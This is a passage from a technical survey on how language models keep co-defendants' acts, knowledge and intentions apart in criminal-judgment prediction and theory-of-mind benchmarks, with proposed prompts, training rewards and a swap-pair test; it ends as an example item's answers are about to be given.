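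Of the studies that test models on whole judgments, *ChJGBench* (Hu, Kong and colleagues, 2026) uses the strongest models. GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok-4 each wrote the reasoning and verdict for 1,022 criminal cases, and the researchers compared the charges for each defendant with the real ones. All four models scored between 0.973 and 0.977 on F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that falls when a model adds wrong charges or omits right ones. They scored lower on the length of the sentence, between 0.724 and 0.786, where 1 means an exact match.

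Charge prediction is easier than the other tasks, which may explain the high scores. The models also received the background section of the judgment, which in China normally names the crime that prosecutors have accused each defendant of, and courts seldom choose a different one. The published scores combine cases with one defendant and cases with several, so the average could hide weaker performance on the latter. None of these studies tested models as recent as GPT-6 Sol or Claude Opus 5.5, and nobody seems to have published an all-correct rate for a leading model of 2026 on cases where the defendants' charges differ.

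### Facts written after the verdict

In all these datasets, the description of the facts comes from the court's judgment. The court had decided who did what and who knew what before the judge wrote it, and the text often states those conclusions outright. In one MUD case, a man fatally stabbed a neighbour in a quarrel, and another person helped him escape justice for 15 years. The helper's crime, harbouring an offender, depends on knowing what the man had done, and the text states that the helper knew. A model only has to connect that clause with the right name. With a real case file, it would have to infer the helper's knowledge from messages, movements and statements that may contradict each other.

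Wang and colleagues removed the names of the charges from the facts in MPMCP so that a model could not copy the answer, but this doesn't make the account neutral. Jeong and Lee (2026), in *OBJECTION! Lawyer Agents Mitigate Guilty Bias in Legal Judgment Prediction*, describe such texts as "prosecutorial narratives written to justify guilt".

The datasets also contain hardly any innocent people. Lu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *The Cases LJP Never Sees*, point out that judgment prediction covers only people whom prosecutors have charged, and that Chinese courts acquit fewer than one in a thousand of them. Ben, in the robbery story, would probably never appear as a defendant. At most, he would be named in the account of someone else's crime. A model that convicted every defendant would score almost perfectly on guilt, and testing it on these datasets would not show that it would also convict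 Ben.

Lu and colleagues therefore collected 4,630 decisions by Chinese prosecutors on whether to bring a case. Models had to choose between prosecution and three reasons for not prosecuting: too little evidence, no criminal liability, or guilt too slight to punish. Recent models had particular trouble recognising people with no criminal liability. Qwen3.6-Max did best, with an F1 of 0.61 for that group, while GPT-5.4 scored 0.30. The test concerns guilt in general, but the results suggest that models would be poor at clearing an innocent companion even if they got the facts about him right.

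Jeong and Lee found the same tendency in South Korea, one of the few other places with comparable data. They collected 3,412 criminal judgments that ended in acquittal. A model that other researchers had trained on artificially created innocent cases still found 82.9% of these real defendants guilty. When Jeong and Lee had a second copy of a small Qwen model argue for the defence at each stage, the share fell to 16.7%. In a separate experiment, the defence arguments reduced wrongful convictions from 53.2% to 10.7% but increased wrongful acquittals from 3.9% to 33.9%. Neither experiment shows whether a model convicted someone because of what a co-defendant did.

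Almost all the evidence on co-defendants is still Chinese. In 2024 Huang and colleagues knew of no judgment prediction research from another country that covered several defendants. Most work elsewhere predicts a single yes-or-no outcome, such as whether the European Court of Human Rights will find a violation. The gap is legal as well as linguistic, because English and American courts ask questions about accessories that Chinese judgments don't record in the same form. A model could do well on MUD without deciding whether someone like Jogee intended to help with a killing or only foresaw it.

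## Separating the actors with prompts and structured steps

People who can't retrain a language model can still prompt it to first work out what a person knew and then judge that person, much as EJudge's element selector first picks out the sentences about one defendant. Steering a model's internal states also leaves its weights unchanged, but it requires access to those states, which most companies keep private.

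### Hiding what a character missed

*Think Twice* (Wilf, Lee and colleagues, 2023) introduced SimToM, which prompts a model twice. The first prompt contains the whole story and asks which events a named character knows about. The second contains only those events and asks the actual question. In one example, a woman fills a cup with whole milk, and a man replaces it with oat milk when she isn't looking. When asked which milk she believes is in the customer's latte, models that read the whole story often answer "oat milk", which is a knowledge leak. SimToM leaves the swap out of the second prompt because she didn't see it.

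On ToMi's false-belief questions, which each have two options, GPT-3.5 got 67% right when it answered directly, 34% when it reasoned step by step and 81% with SimToM. GPT-4 got 26%, 74% and 88%, in the same order.

The improvement depended on the instructions in the first prompt. GPT-3.5 got 32% right when it reasoned in general terms first and answered after a second prompt. It got 59% when it had to list the events a person knew about and answer in response to a single prompt. When people selected those events for it, its score rose to 96%. GPT-3.5 could therefore use a correct account of what someone knew, and most of its remaining mistakes came from getting that account wrong.

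ToMi's narrator reports everything that happens, but a case file has gaps. Wilf and colleagues also tried 30 questions about real-life texts, including a blog post about someone who hadn't replied to a message. GPT-3.5 sometimes inferred the missing thoughts sensibly but often made them up.

### Stating what a character doesn't know

Jeon and Lee (2026) argue in *PICTURE* that a model should leave the story intact and state what a character doesn't know. Hiding events requires a strict output format, such as an exact subset of the story's sentences, and strict formats can make models reason worse. With one hiding method, Llama2-7B failed to produce the required format for more than 95% of questions. Models can also delete information they need to answer correctly. In one ToMi story, a radish is in a crate when Liam leaves, and Owen then moves it to a bottle. Using SimToM, another hiding method,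 GPT-3.5 deleted the sentence about the crate as well as Owen's act. With no information left about the radish, it answered that Liam would look in the bottle.

Their other argument comes from psychology. In the Stroop test, people see the word "blue" in red ink and have to name the colour of the ink. They succeed by ignoring the word, even though it is still there. Jeon and Lee tested whether models could do something similar by adding "does not know that", with the character's name, before each event in a story that the character had missed. Models did much better on false beliefs and no worse on true ones.

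PICTURE makes the model write such statements itself. The prompt asks which events the character does and does not know about and tells the model to think step by step. A second prompt extracts the answer. Jeon and Lee tested it on ToMi, FANToM and BigToM, a benchmark of everyday stories. These are the shares of false-belief questions that two of the models answered correctly:

| Model | Benchmark | Step by step | SimToM | PICTURE |
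|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | BigToM | 90.2% | 91.5% | 96.5% |
| GPT-4o | ToMi | 83.3% | 88.1% | 90.5% |
| GPT-4o | FANToM | 76.8% | 79.6% | 91.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | BigToM | 73.3% | 74.3% | 95.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | ToMi | 72.0% | 75.0% | 85.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | FANToM | 59.9% | 63.7% | 67.1% |

In the main experiment, with GPT-4o and three older models, PICTURE beat the best rival prompt by an average of 7.3 percentage points. The researchers also added a deletion step to PICTURE to test whether hiding information lowered scores. With this step, GPT-3.5's false-belief score fell from 58.1% to 34.6% on FANToM, but by less than two percentage points on ToMi.

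PICTURE can also cause the opposite error. On FANToM questions where the person's belief was true, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 89.0% when it answered directly to 79.6% with PICTURE. A model that looks for things a person doesn't know may find too many, and might clear Cole by deciding that he knew nothing about the theft. On ToMi, however, GPT-4o's accuracy on true beliefs rose from 64.2% to 91.1%. The gains were small on questions about intentions in ToMBench, another theory-of-mind benchmark. GPT-3.5 scored 62.7% on them when it answered directly and 65.9% with PICTURE.

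For legal questions, stating what a person doesn't know has another advantage over deleting it from the story. If a model deleted everything Ben didn't know, the theft would be gone, and the model could no longer judge whether he had helped with it. The sentence "Ben does not know that Ana is going to steal" keeps both the theft and his ignorance of it in the story.

### Four prompts for judging blame

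Yu and colleagues compared four ways of asking the 32 models in SAB-Bench how responsible or blameworthy a person was. The direct prompt forbade reasoning, and the step-by-step prompt requested it. The self-review prompt told the model to give a first answer, check whether it had missed anything important and then revise it if necessary. The theory-guided prompt told it to consider the benchmark's five dimensions, from intention to obligation. The averages cover both responsibility and blame:

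| Prompt | Matched the experts' answer | Rank correlation with the experts |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 40.45% | 0.373 |
| Step by step | 43.13% | 0.397 |
| Self-review | 40.33% | 0.337 |
| Theory-guided | 41.93% | 0.387 |

Step-by-step reasoning improved accuracy by less than three points on average, and the effect varied widely between models. It raised Gemma3-1B's accuracy on responsibility from 16.1% to 39.1% but lowered GPT-5-nano's from 53.0% to 50.8%. GPT-5-nano also did best on blame when it answered directly. The theory-guided prompt raised Kimi-K2.5's accuracy on blame from 51.1% to 58.5% but lowered Gemma3-27B's from 45.6% to 40.4%. This prompt may be weak because it applies the five dimensions to "the case" without specifying whose intention or foreknowledge to consider, so a model could follow it and still judge the general by what the platoon leader knew.

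Self-review hardly changed average accuracy but tended to make the models worse at ranking people. GLM4-9B's rank correlation for responsibility fell from 0.426 to 0.193, although Step-3.7-flash improved from 0.550 to 0.655. Each question concerned only one person, so a model reconsidered the soldier's responsibility without seeing its verdict on the platoon leader, and a small revision could reverse their order.

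Longer reasoning has had mixed results in theory-of-mind tests too. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) found that reasoning models generally did no better than comparable models without reasoning, and that errors clustered in longer answers. Harder questions may lead to longer answers, but limiting the length of the reasoning also improved performance, so length itself probably caused some of the errors. De Haan and colleagues were more favourable to reasoning, but they tested whether models could handle altered versions of familiar stories.

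### A table for each actor

A more structured approach is to have the model record the facts about each person before it judges anyone. Some legal tools built on language models already do parts of this. In *VERDICT* (2026), a model playing a court clerk extracts the perpetrator's intent, the acts and their consequences, and is told not to convict anyone or name a charge. *LegalGraphRAG* (2026) has a model count the separate criminal acts and cite the evidence before it applies the law. In *Multimodal Multi-Agent Empowered Legal Judgment Prediction* (2026), one model extracts the defendant's identity, the details of the crime and the motive, and another combines these with the full case text. *Meta Context Engineering via Agentic Skill Evolution* (2026) includes instructions to match each act to a charge and to look for "THIS defendant's other acts".

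None of these instructions asks for a separate record of each person's knowledge and intention. *JPO* leaves separate chains of reasoning for each defendant to future work. The following procedure is therefore a proposal, which no study seems to have tested as a whole:

1. List every actor, including those whom nobody accuses.
2. Record each actor's acts, knowledge, intentions and duties, and quote the words that support each entry.
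3. Write "not stated" where the text gives no answer, and label inferences.
4. Judge one actor at a time.
5. Check the verdicts against each other.

Applied to the short account of the robbery, before the fuller table of facts, it gives these main entries:

| Actor | Entry | Supporting words | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Stole and wounded a customer | "Ana robs a shop and wounds a customer with a knife" | Stated |
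| Ana | Meant to steal and to wound | The same words | Inferred |
| Ben | Drove Ana to the shop | "Ben drove her there" | Stated |
| Ben | Thought she was collecting a debt | "believing she was collecting a debt" | Stated |
| Ben | Whether he knew about the knife | None | Not stated |
| Cole | Left the till open for Ana | "left the till open for her" | Stated |
| Cole | Knew about the theft but not the knife | "He knew about the theft but not the knife" | Stated |
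| Cole | Meant to help her steal | Both quotations about Cole | Inferred |
| Cole | Had a duty to look after the money | "who works in the shop" | Inferred |

From these entries, the model should find Ana guilty of the theft and the wounding, Cole guilty of helping with the theft, and Ben not guilty of helping with it. The last step confirms that Cole's guilt makes sense, because Ana committed the theft he helped with. The gap about Ben and the knife doesn't affect the verdict on the theft, but if a prosecutor accuses Ben of helping with the wounding, the model should not fill that gap with a guess.

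Suppose the model enters "He knew about the theft but not the knife" under Ben. "He" refers to Cole, but Ben is also a man, and models sometimes link pronouns to the wrong person. The model then finds Ben guilty of helping with the theft. It has no evidence that Cole knew about the theft, so it treats the open till as carelessness.

Checking the quotation wouldn't reveal the error, because the quotation is genuine. Comparing the verdicts wouldn't reveal it either, because they are consistent with each other and would be correct if Ben and Cole had swapped knowledge. But Ben's entries contradict each other, because he can't have both believed in the debt and known about the theft. The model should look for such contradictions before it reaches any verdict, and each quotation should include enough text to identify every "he" and "she".

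Early errors like this do occur in PICTURE. Jeon and Lee examined 50 ToMi questions that GPT-3.5 had answered wrongly and found a mistaken account of the character's perspective in 80% of them. In one story, Emma is in the room when Alexander moves some peas, and she leaves afterwards. The model wrote that she had left before he moved them, and its final answer followed from that mistake. One possible remedy is Thought Tracing, which de Haan and colleagues mention. It keeps several weighted hypotheses about what a character is thinking, which might prevent a single doubtful entry from deciding the verdict.

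A table is also a strict format, so it could make a model reason worse in the way Jeon and Lee describe. Letting the model write freely about each person before it fills in the table might reduce this risk. The full story should stay in the prompt so the model can correct an entry.

### One actor at a time or all together

If a model judges Ben from his entries alone, it can't use Cole's knowledge against him. But a person is an accessory only if someone else commits a crime. Cole's entries show that he left a till open and meant to help with a theft, but not that anyone stole the money. Under Chinese law, a court also can't decide whether someone played a secondary part without considering what the others did. Lyu and colleagues' model predicted charges less accurately without its step for working out who helped whom.

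Judging everyone in one answer preserves these relations, but the model may give everyone the same verdict. The answer format can also make it harder to clear someone. *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling LLMs for Legal Reasoning* (2025) includes a prompt for MUD that requests every defendant's charge in one answer. The prompt has a list of charges to choose from but no instruction for a defendant who committed no crime. Hu and colleagues also had models write one judgment for the whole case, but their instructions for extracting the charges allow an empty list for a defendant.

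Researchers have asked models to judge one person at a time and to judge everyone together, but they don't seem to have compared the two approaches on the same cases. Yu and colleagues and Wang and colleagues asked about one person at a time, but the model still read the whole story each time, so it could use a sentence about the wrong person. The studies that judged everyone together used different cases, models and scores, so their results can't show which approach works better.

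A compromise, also untested, would use both. The model would record each actor's acts, knowledge and intentions in a separate pass, then read all the entries together to decide who helped whom and who is responsible for another's act. During the joint pass, it could change an entry only if it quoted a sentence about that actor. It could then connect Cole's open till with Ana's theft without assuming that he knew about the knife because she did.

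## Training models to keep actors apart

Training could teach a model to keep each person's acts and intentions separate by default, without instructions in every prompt. Nobody seems to have trained a model specifically to do this. The nearest evidence comes from training on stories about people's beliefs and on criminal judgments, mostly with open models of up to 8 billion parameters, which are far weaker than the leading models of 2026.

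Researchers have trained models to keep actors apart in two ways. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce correct answers. In reinforcement learning, the model writes several answers, a program gives each one a score, called the reward, and training makes the high-scoring answers more likely. If the reward depends only on the final answer, the model can get a high reward even when faulty reasoning led to the right answer.

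### ExploreToM

*Explore Theory-of-Mind* (Sclar, Yu and colleagues, 2024) introduced ExploreToM, a program that writes stories about what characters believe and works out the answers to questions about them. A language model first suggests characters, a place and objects that fit together. The program then builds a plot from actions such as entering a room, moving an object or telling someone something in private. After each action, it updates a record of what every character believes.

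Suppose Beth salts an apple while Anne is out of the kitchen and Diane watches in secret. The program records that Beth and Diane know about the salt, that Anne doesn't, and that Beth is unaware of Diane. It takes the answers to its questions from this record, not from a language model. When people checked 100 questions, 99% of the answers were right.

To find hard stories, ExploreToM uses A* search, a standard method for exploring many possible paths. It extends an unfinished story by three actions at a time, asks the target model questions about each extension, and continues from the story s with the lowest value of

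f(s) = g(s) + h(s)

Here g(s) is the share of questions that the model answers correctly, and h(s) is a penalty of at most 0.1 that grows as fewer random continuations meet the requirements for the finished story, such as the number of people. The search therefore favours stories that the model gets wrong but that can still meet those requirements. With some sets of actions, GPT-4o answered only 9% of first-order questions correctly and Llama-3.1-70B answered none. Most of the difficulty didn't come from the search, since its stories were only two percentage points harder than those the researchers got by generating many stories and keeping the hardest.

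Sclar and colleagues call a question "interesting" if its answer depends on which person it asks about. "Does Anne know that the apple is salted?" is interesting because the answer would be different for Beth. Only questions like this can show that a model has mixed people up, but when the researchers generated stories at random from simple movements, at least 78% contained none. Such questions are also rare in court data, since co-defendants seldom face different charges. The researchers also varied the share of training stories that contained interesting questions and found that a high share was crucial for doing well on ToMi.

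They then fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on 79,700 questions. Its accuracy rose from 68% to 95% on ToMi, from 30% to 59% on Hi-ToM and from 75% to 81% on BigToM. It also did well on ExploreToM stories with more people than its training stories, which had two to four. But it stayed close to zero on FANToM. Sclar and colleagues suggest this was because FANToM's conversations can exceed 1,000 tokens, while the training texts had at most 300.

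### Patterns in the benchmarks

Other researchers have since trained models on ExploreToM and tested them on Hi-ToM, with the opposite result. Sarangi and Salam used reinforcement learning in *Small LLMs Do Not Learn a Generalizable Theory of Mind* (2025), and Zhong, Lai and colleagues tried both methods in *From Shortcuts to Reasoning* (2026).

| Study | Model | Method | Hi-ToM before | Hi-ToM after |
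|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sclar and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | Fine-tuning | 30% | 59% |
| Sarangi and Salam | Qwen2.5-7B | Reinforcement learning | 44.4% | 37.1% |
| Zhong and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | Fine-tuning | 43.6% | 34.2% |
| Zhong and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | Reinforcement learning | 43.6% | 35.3% |

The studies differ in their models, training data and starting scores, so it isn't clear why only the first found an improvement. But ExploreToM evidently doesn't reliably produce the gain on Hi-ToM.

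Sarangi and Salam trained a separate copy of Qwen2.5-7B on each combination of the benchmarks ExploreToM, Hi-ToM and FANToM, using 900 examples from each benchmark. All seven copies improved on the benchmarks they had trained on. The copy trained only on FANToM's yes-or-no questions went from 27.0% to 91.5% on those questions. When it had to list the people who knew something in similar conversations, it scored 40.9%, slightly below the original model's 43.0%. On OpenToM, a benchmark of longer stories that no copy had trained on, the copies scored between 56.9% and 61.8%, and the original model scored 59.2%.

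The results on Hi-ToM show most clearly that the model had learned a pattern, because a model that had learned to reason about nested beliefs should not do best on the most deeply nested ones. Training on first-, second- and third-order questions raised its score from 65.8% to 73.3% on first-order questions and from 34.2% to 94.2% on fourth-order questions, which it was not trained on.

Zhong and colleagues found a rule that could explain this. In 99% of Hi-ToM's third- and fourth-order questions, the answer is the place where the object was when the first person named in the question left. The rule ignores everyone else in the question. It also fits the finding by You and colleagues that few of Hi-ToM's fourth-order questions are really fourth-order.

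ExploreToM has shortcuts too. Zhong and colleagues could answer 87% of its questions with two rules: name the room that the story mentions or emphasises, and name the last container it mentions. The A* search looks for questions that one particular model gets wrong, but a much simpler rule may still answer them correctly, so a story that GPT-4o fails on doesn't necessarily require keeping track of beliefs.

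Very small models can learn such patterns as well. In *Do Theory of Mind Benchmarks Need Explicit Human-like Reasoning in Language Models?* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), reinforcement learning raised the accuracy of a 0.5-billion-parameter model on fourth-order questions from 23.8% to 85.8%. A 1.5-billion-parameter model improved from 40.7% to 79.2% on Hi-ToM, while its answers became 88% shorter. The researchers call this change "reasoning collapse" because the smaller models stopped working through the story and often just repeated the answer. The 7-billion-parameter models kept their reasoning. Fine-tuning on the answers alone worked about as well as reinforcement learning, which also suggests that these benchmarks don't require a model to reason about beliefs step by step.

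### Training on cleaner data

Zhong and colleagues checked eight benchmarks for shortcuts and found none in four of them, including OpenToM and ToMATO, a set of questions about conversations. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on OpenToM and tested it on all three benchmarks below:

| Training on OpenToM | OpenToM | ToMATO | ExploreToM |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.4% | 67.5% | 62.0% |
| Fine-tuning on answers | 83.1% | 56.8% | 63.5% |
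| Reinforcement learning with written reasoning | 89.1% | 70.4% | 71.0% |

Reinforcement learning improved the model's accuracy on both benchmarks it had not trained on, although the gain on ToMATO was small. Sarangi and Salam had used the same base model, so its size can't fully explain their negative result. All three of their training sets were among the four datasets in which Zhong and colleagues found shortcuts. The cleaner benchmarks may still contain unnoticed patterns, and their questions stop at second-order beliefs.

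Zhong and colleagues also rewrote stories so that a small change reversed the answer, for example by replacing "like" with "dislike". On OpenToM, the fine-tuned model's accuracy fell from 83.1% on the original stories to 66.0% on the rewritten ones, while the accuracy of the model trained with reinforcement learning fell from 89.1% to 81.2%. Even if neither model ever got both versions of a story wrong, the fine-tuned model must have got both right in at least 49% of pairs, and the other model in at least 70%. The rewrites change what a person wants rather than who wants it, but the same comparison would work for swap pairs.

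Three doctoral students examined the mistakes the model still made after reinforcement learning and found that about half of the genuine ones came from losing track of the person or object in question. In some, the model treated a question about what one person thinks another believes as a question about only one person's belief.

### What legal rewards check

*JPO* presents a training method for predicting Chinese criminal judgments. In its first stage, a larger model writes explanations that go from the facts to the law articles, the charge and the sentence, and a smaller model learns to write them too. The second stage uses reinforcement learning with the reward

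R = 0.75 · R(legal) + 0.0625 · R(structure) + 0.1875 · R(consistency)

The legal part mainly compares the predicted articles, charges and sentence with the court's. For charges, it multiplies the share of predicted charges that are correct by the share of correct charges that the model predicted. If Cole is guilty only of theft but the model also gives him Ana's wounding charge, this score is 1/2 · 1 = 0.5 instead of 1. The structure part checks that all four steps are present and long enough. The consistency part estimates whether the articles fit the facts, the charge fits the articles and the sentence is typical for the charge.

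The second stage of training raised Qwen2.5-7B's score on charges from 0.871 to 0.928 and its score on sentences from 0.422 to 0.551. In the 800 cases with several defendants, a kind the model was not trained on, the charge score rose from 0.643 to 0.724. The gap in charge scores between the two kinds of case narrowed only from 0.228 to 0.204, which suggests that the second stage mostly improved legal prediction in general rather than the ability to tell defendants apart.

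The consistency reward could miss a mix-up if used unchanged on cases with several defendants, because it estimates which articles fit the facts of the whole case. An article on wounding would fit the robbery because of what Ana did, even if the model applied it to Cole. Cole's charge and sentence could then follow consistently from Ana's act, and only the comparison with the court's verdict on Cole would reveal the mistake.

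Yang and colleagues trained LegalEvolver to write better search queries. In one of their examples, a man borrows a phone and runs off with it. A search for the elements of fraud misses the main question of whether the victim meant to give up the phone or only to lend it. The researchers had a model compare successful and failed attempts at the same case and turn the differences between their queries into rubrics, or lists of scoring criteria. During training, a larger model scores every query against a rubric, and the reward combines the average score with the accuracy of the judgment and its format. The researchers update the rubrics after each round so that the criteria still suit the model as it changes.

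LegalEvolver's rubric reward raised average accuracy on articles, charges and prison terms from 63.4% to 65.2% on CMDL, and from 60.0% to 61.2% on CAIL2018, where each case has one defendant. LegalEvolver produces a separate judgment for each defendant, but its rubrics score a query on whether it includes the decisive facts and addresses an open legal question. A query about Cole could therefore score well on both even if it mentioned Ana's knife.

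Neither reward checks facts person by person. HRN and EJudge come closer, since they look for each defendant's part before choosing a charge, but they don't use reinforcement learning. Zhong and colleagues tested an extra reward for naming the right people. For a question about what Ben thinks Cole knows, the model earned it only if it named Ben as the person thinking and Cole as the person he was thinking about. Accuracy rose by only 1.4 percentage points on OpenToM and 1.9 on ToMATO, while switching to a different reinforcement-learning algorithm without the extra reward raised it by 1.7 and 1.1 points. The reward also checks only whether the model understood the question, so a model could earn it and still confuse what Ben knew with what Cole knew.

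### A recipe using swap pairs

The proposed recipe below combines these methods with the table of facts described for prompts. No study seems to have tested it.

1. Generate swap pairs from a table of facts. A program fills in each actor's acts, knowledge, intentions and duties, and works out the verdicts with fixed rules. It then exchanges one act or mental state between two actors and works out the verdicts again.
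2. Vary the names, the order of mention, the actors' genders and the number of actors.
3. Include cases in which guilt properly extends to several people.
4. Train the model to fill in the table as well as to give the verdicts.
5. Reward a pair only if both versions are right.
6. Keep whole types of story out of training and use them only for testing.

The rules in the first step should come from a single legal system, and the stories should have clear answers under it, which excludes disputed questions such as whether the stabbing was foreseeable. The program should also write the stories from templates at first. When Sclar and colleagues had a language model turn their plots into natural prose, human agreement with the answers fell from 99% to 89%. If errors like these occurred independently in the two versions of a story, both sets of answers would be right in only about 79% of pairs (0.89²),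 and the reward would penalize a correct model in the rest. One solution is to rewrite the first version in natural prose, check it, and then change only the clauses that the swap affects.

A swap pair removes some of the patterns a model could use to guess the answer. If the driver is innocent in one version and guilty in the other, neither his name nor his job predicts the verdict. The other variations target weaknesses found in experiments on binding. Stories with ten or more people test whether the model confuses people listed next to each other in the middle of a list, and stories with only men or only women prevent it from using "he" or "she" to identify the right person.

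Cases of shared guilt keep the model from learning that a companion is always innocent. In some of these cases, Ben and Cole should both know about the theft. If they swap tasks, so that Cole drives and Ben leaves the till open, both are still accessories and the verdicts on the theft should stay the same. Other cases could apply Chinese law, under which a ringleader answers for all of the group's crimes but an ordinary member does not.

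### Rewarding both versions or neither

The reward for a pair is

R = c₁ · c₂

where c₁ and c₂ are the scores for the two versions. For version v,

cᵥ = ∏ᵢ [entries for actor i are right] · [verdict on actor i is right]

The square brackets again equal 1 for true and 0 for false. The symbol ∏ multiplies the results for all actors, so a single mistake about anyone in either version reduces the reward to 0.

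In the robbery story, suppose the question is who is guilty of the theft, either as principal or as accessory. The correct answer is Ana and Cole in the first version and Ana and Ben in the second. Four imagined models would do as follows:

| Model | Verdicts right in first version | Verdicts right in second version | Average | Pair reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always convicts Ana and the driver | 1 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 67% | 0 |
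| Always convicts all three | 2 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 67% | 0 |
| Swaps the two men's acts but not their knowledge | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 100% | 0 |
| Gets every entry and verdict right | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 100% | 1 |

A reward for average accuracy would give the first two models 0.67, even though neither uses the clause about the debt. The entries have to count because the third model would fail in a story where the two acts had different legal consequences.

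The model must answer the two versions in separate prompts, because it could otherwise compare them and guess that the verdicts should be swapped. Each attempt consists of one answer to each version, and both answers receive the pair's reward. The model makes several attempts at the same pair, and training reinforces those that score above average.

Such a strict reward gives a weak model very little to learn from. With three actors, and four entries and a verdict for each, a pair contains 30 items. If a model gets each item right 80% of the time and its errors are independent, it gets all 30 right in about one attempt in 800. In a group of eight attempts, every reward would usually be 0, so the rewards would not distinguish better attempts from worse ones. At 95% accuracy per item, about one attempt in five would succeed. Training should therefore begin with fine-tuning on correct tables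 and short stories about two people, and use the pair reward only once the model sometimes succeeds.

### How the training could fail

The model might learn the template instead of the task. If the guilty helper's name always appears next to the word "knew", the model could get both versions of every pair right by convicting whoever is named next to that word. The stories should therefore include innocent uses of "knew", such as "Ben knew the way to the shop", and express guilty knowledge with different words.

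Zhong and colleagues check for such rules by showing a language model some of the examples, asking it to propose shortcuts, and running each one as a simple program on new examples. They count a rule as a plausible shortcut if it beats guessing, or always giving the most common answer, by at least 20 percentage points. Developers can then remove these patterns from the training set before training. After training, the main check is to test the model on story types kept out of the training set. A model trained on robberies and frauds should also do well on a hospital error or a poisoning. The results on FANToM and Hi-ToM suggest that the test should also change the form of the question and compare easy cases with hard ones.

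The model may also learn to give people different verdicts regardless of what they did. If exactly one helper is guilty in every training pair, it only has to decide which one. A test set could check for this by including equal numbers of stories in which both helpers are guilty, neither is, and only one is. A model that always gives the helpers different verdicts would get at most a third right. Counting wrongful convictions and wrongful acquittals separately would also show whether training had reduced spillovers only by making the model miss shared guilt.

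The model might also fill in a correct table and then ignore it. Reasoning collapse shows that a model can earn a reward without useful reasoning, and in about 15% of the errors that Zhong and colleagues examined, the model reasoned correctly but chose the wrong answer. *JPO* reports a test in which people with legal training changed one decisive fact, such as the amount of a drug, in each of 500 cases. The prediction changed in the expected direction in 83% of cases, compared with 61% after the first stage alone. The answer therefore depends on the facts, but the model could have taken the new fact directly from the case without using its written reasoning.

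A more direct check is to change the table and leave the story as it is. After the model has written that Ben believed in the debt, a tester replaces the entry with "Ben knew of the theft", removes the supporting quotation and lets the model continue from there. If the verdicts depend on the table, the model should now convict Ben, and its verdicts on Ana and Cole should stay the same. The tester should not tell the model to trust the table, because that would test whether it follows instructions. If the model corrects the entry to match the story, the tester should count that case separately, not as a failure.

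Finally, training can damage other skills. When Sclar and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, its accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge and problem-solving, fell only from 69% to 67%. Lu and colleagues found much worse damage with a different model and different settings. Fine-tuning on short answers reduced their models' scores on a set of school maths problems almost to zero, while reinforcement learning left them unchanged. The fine-tuned models may have stopped writing out the intermediate steps, which a multiple-choice test might not reveal. Developers should therefore test general knowledge, mathematics, long written answers and ordinary cases in which a single defendant acted alone, both before and after training. If any of these scores falls, they can mix general examples into the training data, as Sclar and colleagues suggest, or stop training earlier.

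## Building a test for mixed-up actors

A good test for mix-ups would catch a model that attributes Cole's knowledge to Ben, but would not penalise one that distinguishes the two men and judges both severely. Most benchmarks can't separate these models, because they score only a verdict or ask about only one person. The design below combines questions about each step with swap pairs and several controls. Researchers have used most of these parts separately, but nobody seems to have combined them.

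### Errors in finished judgments

In *AR-BENCH*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can find mistakes in judgments that a court has already issued. They collected 8,700 Chinese criminal judgments and altered some of them. A model has to decide whether a judgment contains an error, say whether the error concerns the charge, prison term or fine, and correct it.

The benchmark has six types of error: a charge that resembles the right one, a missing charge, a prison term outside the legal limits, a term that ignores mitigating or aggravating circumstances, and two kinds of fine outside the limits. None involves the wrong person. Li and colleagues left out every case with more than one defendant because such cases are complex to review, so no judgment in the benchmark can give one defendant's sentence to another.

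Models found errors more accurately than they corrected them. Qwen3-Max correctly identified whether a judgment contained an error in 92.0% of cases and the type of error in 94.8%, but only 74.1% of its corrections were right. GPT-5.1 scored 86.4%, 89.4% and 50.9% on the same three measures.

The same method could test for mix-ups if it included a seventh type of error. In the burglary by Wang, Liu and Xu, for example, an altered judgment could credit Liu with Xu's surrender and swap the two men's sentences. The tester would have to change the court's reasoning as well. Otherwise, a model could catch the error without checking the facts, by noticing that the reasoning and the sentence disagree. In one comparison, Li and colleagues found that Qwen3-Max judged 97.1% of cases correctly when the original reasoning accompanied an altered judgment, and 94.6% when the reasoning contained the error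 too.

*LexAgentHallu* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark for legal agents, which are models that plan their work and use search tools. One of its 27 types of error is "party confusion", in which the agent mixes up the parties' roles. The headline figures combine all the types, so they don't show how common party confusion is. The benchmark's multiple-choice and similar questions include only those that six other models had failed on every attempt, so its high error rates don't apply to ordinary legal questions.

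When the agents they tested reached the right answer, a model acting as judge still found at least one legal or factual error in the reasoning in 68% of cases, on average. Many of these errors may not have involved mixing up people, but the result is a good reason to test the steps as well as the verdict.

### Five layers of questions

The test has five layers of questions about every actor, including those whom nobody accuses:

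1. Act: what did this person do?
2. Knowledge: what did they know or believe at the time?
3. Intention: what were they trying to bring about?
4. Responsibility: are they to blame for the outcome?
5. Legal role: under a named legal system, are they a principal, an accessory or neither?

The tester looks for the first layer at which the answers about a person go wrong, because the later mistakes probably follow from it.

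Each question should go in a separate prompt with the full story. Otherwise, a model's earlier answer that Ben knew nothing can serve as a reminder when it judges him, and such reminders greatly improved some models' answers about Mary and the mouldy crisps. In a second run, the tester can deliberately provide reminders by supplying the correct answers to the earlier layers. If the model now clears Ben, it can apply the rule and was only wrong about the facts concerning him. If it still convicts him, it is making a separate error in reaching the verdict.

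### One item in full

The first version of the story reads:

> Ana took the money from a shop's till and wounded a customer with a knife. Ben had driven her to the shop. Cole, who works there, had left the till open for her. Cole knew that Ana was going to steal. Ben believed that the shop owed her the money and that she was only collecting it. Neither Ben nor Cole knew about the knife.

The second version exchanges the two men's names in the fourth and fifth sentences, so that Ben knew about the theft and Cole believed in the debt. Everything else stays the same. The story repeats the men's names instead of using "he", so a misread pronoun can't cause a mistake about them. These are the correct answers:

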